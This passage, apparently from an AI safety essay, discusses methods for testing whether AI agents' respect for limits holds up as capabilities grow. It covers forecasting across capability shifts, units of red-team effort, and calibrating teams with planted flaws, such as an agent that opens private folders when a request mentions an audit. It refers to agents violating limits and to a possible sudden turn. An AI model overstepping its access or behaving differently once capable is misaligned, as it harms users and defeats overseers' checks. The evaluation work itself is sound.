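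Soares and Byrnes's objection to tests on current models applies here too, since nobody can stage the decisive shift in advance. Learning new office software is nothing like acting on scientific discoveries that no human has made. The objection would hold for any single study, but a series could reveal more. Researchers could measure the gap for several small shifts, publish a forecast for a much larger one, and then test it. They could do the same from one generation of models to the next. If the forecasts were usually accurate, people who expect a sudden turn would have to explain why the pattern should break. If the forecasts kept failing, tests on current models would be a poor guide to future ones. That would weaken the case for citing such tests as reassurance and for citing today's misbehaving agents as evidence of the turn.

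Another objection is that equal search effort has no agreed unit. It could mean equal numbers of attempts, equal spending or equal hours of skilled work. For example, if a full run of an office task costs $5 and an attempt to provoke a violation costs $1, a budget of $10,000 buys 2,000 runs or 10,000 attempts. The researchers can partly address this by publishing results at every level of effort, measured both by number of attempts and by cost. If respect for limits falls further than completion at every level by both measures, the choice of unit does not affect the conclusion. If the answer changes with the unit, the data do not support a general claim.

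People may also be better at finding one kind of failure than the other. To check, the researchers could plant two flaws in a copy of the agent, each affecting one task in a hundred. For example, the agent might miscalculate totals whenever a report contains two currencies, and open private folders whenever a request mentions an audit. If one team needs 200 attempts to find the wrong totals and the other needs 2,000 to find the opened folders, the researchers could increase the second team's budget until both teams find their flaws about equally often. This calibration would be rough, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but it would be better than assuming that teams with equal budgets search equally thoroughly.
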